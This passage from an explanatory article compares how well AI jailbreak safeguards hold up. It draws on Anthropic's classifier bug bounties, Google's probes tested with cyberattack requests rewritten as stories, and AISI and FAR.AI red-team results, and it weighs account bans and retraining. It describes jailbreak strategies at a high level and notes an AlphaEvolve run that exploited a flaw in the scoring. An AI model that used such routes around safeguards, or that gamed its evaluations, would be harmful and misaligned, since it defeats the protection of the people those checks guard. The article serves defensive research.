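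Sharma and colleagues later replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against other systems. About 14% succeeded against the model's trained refusals alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with input and output classifiers together. Newer classifiers, with a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic, did better still. But replaying old prompts is a static test, because the participants had adapted them to the prototype and nobody had yet tried to get past its replacement.

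A public demo in February 2025 let people try to get past a safeguard against chemical weapons misuse. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

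The demo made attacks easier in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the participants needed no more total effort than the first programme had used, which suggests that the prototype succeeded partly because of its extreme refusal rate.

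### Four systems in 2026

To compare systems, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) count high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get passing answers to more than five of eight questions. The researchers divide this count by the number of queries because people attacked some systems much more than others.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
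|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

Four of the attacks on the last generation of safeguards got the model to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier also got answers to all eight, and took 100 hours to find. Participants in the bounty programme found no such attack on either of the two cascades.

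The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the last generation's rate, its 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the last generation, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. That estimate treats the vulnerabilities as independent, but one skilled participant may find several, so the evidence may be weaker than it suggests.

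The discovery times are just as uncertain. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But with only one successful attack, the minimum is also the mean, and the two-stage cascade had a slightly higher mean of 33 hours. The minimum also tends to fall as people find more vulnerabilities, which puts the last-generation system, with 13 vulnerabilities, at a disadvantage.

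The terms also changed between tests. For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal attacks, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with rubrics. These changes should have made successful attacks more likely. But participants also no longer needed credits to send queries, which may have encouraged them to send more weak ones and so lowered the rate. The guarded models also differ, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model behind them.

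According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty hunters had made 569,000 queries without finding one. A failed search by one group is therefore weak evidence about what a better-equipped group could find.

### Stories that get past Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google are more pessimistic. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, although they recommend the probes for other reasons.

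To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request for help with a cyberattack as part of a story. They checked that the guarded model's response was still harmful, so that rewrites that had lost the original meaning wouldn't count. The table gives the share of prompts that each classifier missed.

| Classifier | Plain short attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
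|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-means probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The rolling-means probe did very well on known jailbreaks but missed over 40% of the stories. A company that tested it only on published attacks would badly overestimate how well it works. Another probe missed only 3.94% of the stories but flagged 44% of long benign prompts.

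This test is only loosely adaptive, because the attacker rewrote each request only once and could not try again. The researchers had first built a more elaborate attacker that revised its prompts after each failure, but it did not do significantly better. They also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instruction for writing the stories. In early runs it produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. These prompts exploited a weakness in the test rather than in the classifier, as had also happened with Anthropic's rubric.

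### What independent testers found

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that attacks models for their developers. The team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another, released six months later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed for biological misuse. But the team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

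Davies calls time a rough metric, and his team already knew the ten-minute attack. The differences within a single model are more informative. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. This fits his view that the gains come mostly from targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, and only slightly from models becoming more capable.

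FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four newer models in 2026 with combinations of more than 60 published attack techniques (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on each model. It called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Cost to find one |
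|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an attacker who knows what tends to work is much more dangerous than one who guesses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying paper, also reports that the expert-guided attacks were more likely to work in several domains at once.

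The zeros are good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist published techniques, but FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and the test doesn't cover attackers who invent new techniques. The $14,200 was spent on a search that failed, so a successful attack could cost slightly or vastly more.

### Does a higher cost amount to a defence?

Few people in this field expect a classifier to stop every attack. They disagree about how much it helps to make attacks expensive.

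Anthropic holds that classifiers make the jailbreaks that still get through take far more effort to find. If so, attacks should take more time and money as companies invest in safeguards, and people with little skill should give up or move to a weaker model. AISI's 40-fold increase and the gap between FAR.AI's four models are both consistent with this.

The opposing position is that no fixed detector will withstand somebody who studies it. Kramár and colleagues describe robust protection as extremely challenging, if not impossible, and cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, which found that attackers who know the defence can get past most existing safeguards. If this position is right, skilled people will break every classifier given enough time, and classifiers will get easier to break as attack methods improve. Anthropic's demo, which was broken on its sixth day, fits this prediction,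 as does AISI's record. Davies also leans this way, saying that his team has answered every improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks.

These predictions mostly don't conflict, so the same evidence can support both. A better test would leave one classifier unchanged for a year and measure whether experts break it faster over time. None of the studies here did that.

The protection gained by making a jailbreak hard to find also depends on whether every attacker has to find it themselves. If an expert spends 100 hours on a universal jailbreak and publishes it, the next person may need five minutes to use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, scores jailbreaks for cyberattacks from 0 to 3 on how easy they are to discover and,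 separately, on how easy they are to deploy. It also scores how widely they work and how much they add to what an attacker could already do, and gives the last of these the most weight.

I think the cost argument is convincing for novices working alone, the main concern in Anthropic's threat model. It is much weaker for a well-funded group, or for any jailbreak that spreads before the company notices.

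### Banning accounts and retraining classifiers

The 63% in the repeated-tries example assumes that the attacker can fail 99 times without consequences. Suppose instead that the service suspends an account after its third flag. The attacker then succeeds only if one of the first three tries passes:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

If a service suspends accounts after three flags, an attacker needs more than 30 accounts to get 100 tries. An innocent user who sends 100 requests at an FPR of 0.1% has only about a 0.015% chance of reaching three flags, if false alarms are independent. But false alarms tend to fall on the same people. A biologist whose requests have an FPR of 10% would almost certainly lose the account within 100 requests, so repeated flags should start a review, and the reviewer should decide whether to suspend the account.

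Account bans would have changed Anthropic's tests considerably. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 queries to the production system, so if the service had closed accounts after 1,000 such queries, an average attacker would have needed about 200 accounts to find one. But the best attackers need far fewer queries than average, and they can also develop a jailbreak on another company's model and then use it on the protected one.

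Retraining limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. If attackers need 30 days to find a new jailbreak and the company needs three days to notice and block it, a working jailbreak exists for 3 / 33, or about 9%, of the time. If the company takes 30 days, one exists 50% of the time. A company can shorten this delay by investigating accounts with many failed attempts, or by having the model assess finished conversations, though the prompt that fooled the model may fool that check too. Every update also needs testing on older attacks, because when Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one attack family, MTK stopped detecting some attacks from other families.

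*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse (2025)* shows how a developer could include all of this in one estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer pays skilled outsiders to attack the safeguards, gives them at least as much information as a novice would have, and measures how long they take. It then adds the time attackers would lose to account bans and uses a model of the threat to convert the total effort into expected harm.

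The developer must not train the safeguard on the outside testers' queries, except to fix vulnerabilities they report. Otherwise it could learn the testers' habits and seem stronger than it would be against other attackers. The estimate must also include the harm that could occur over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, so that the developer has time to respond when someone finds an attack the testers missed.
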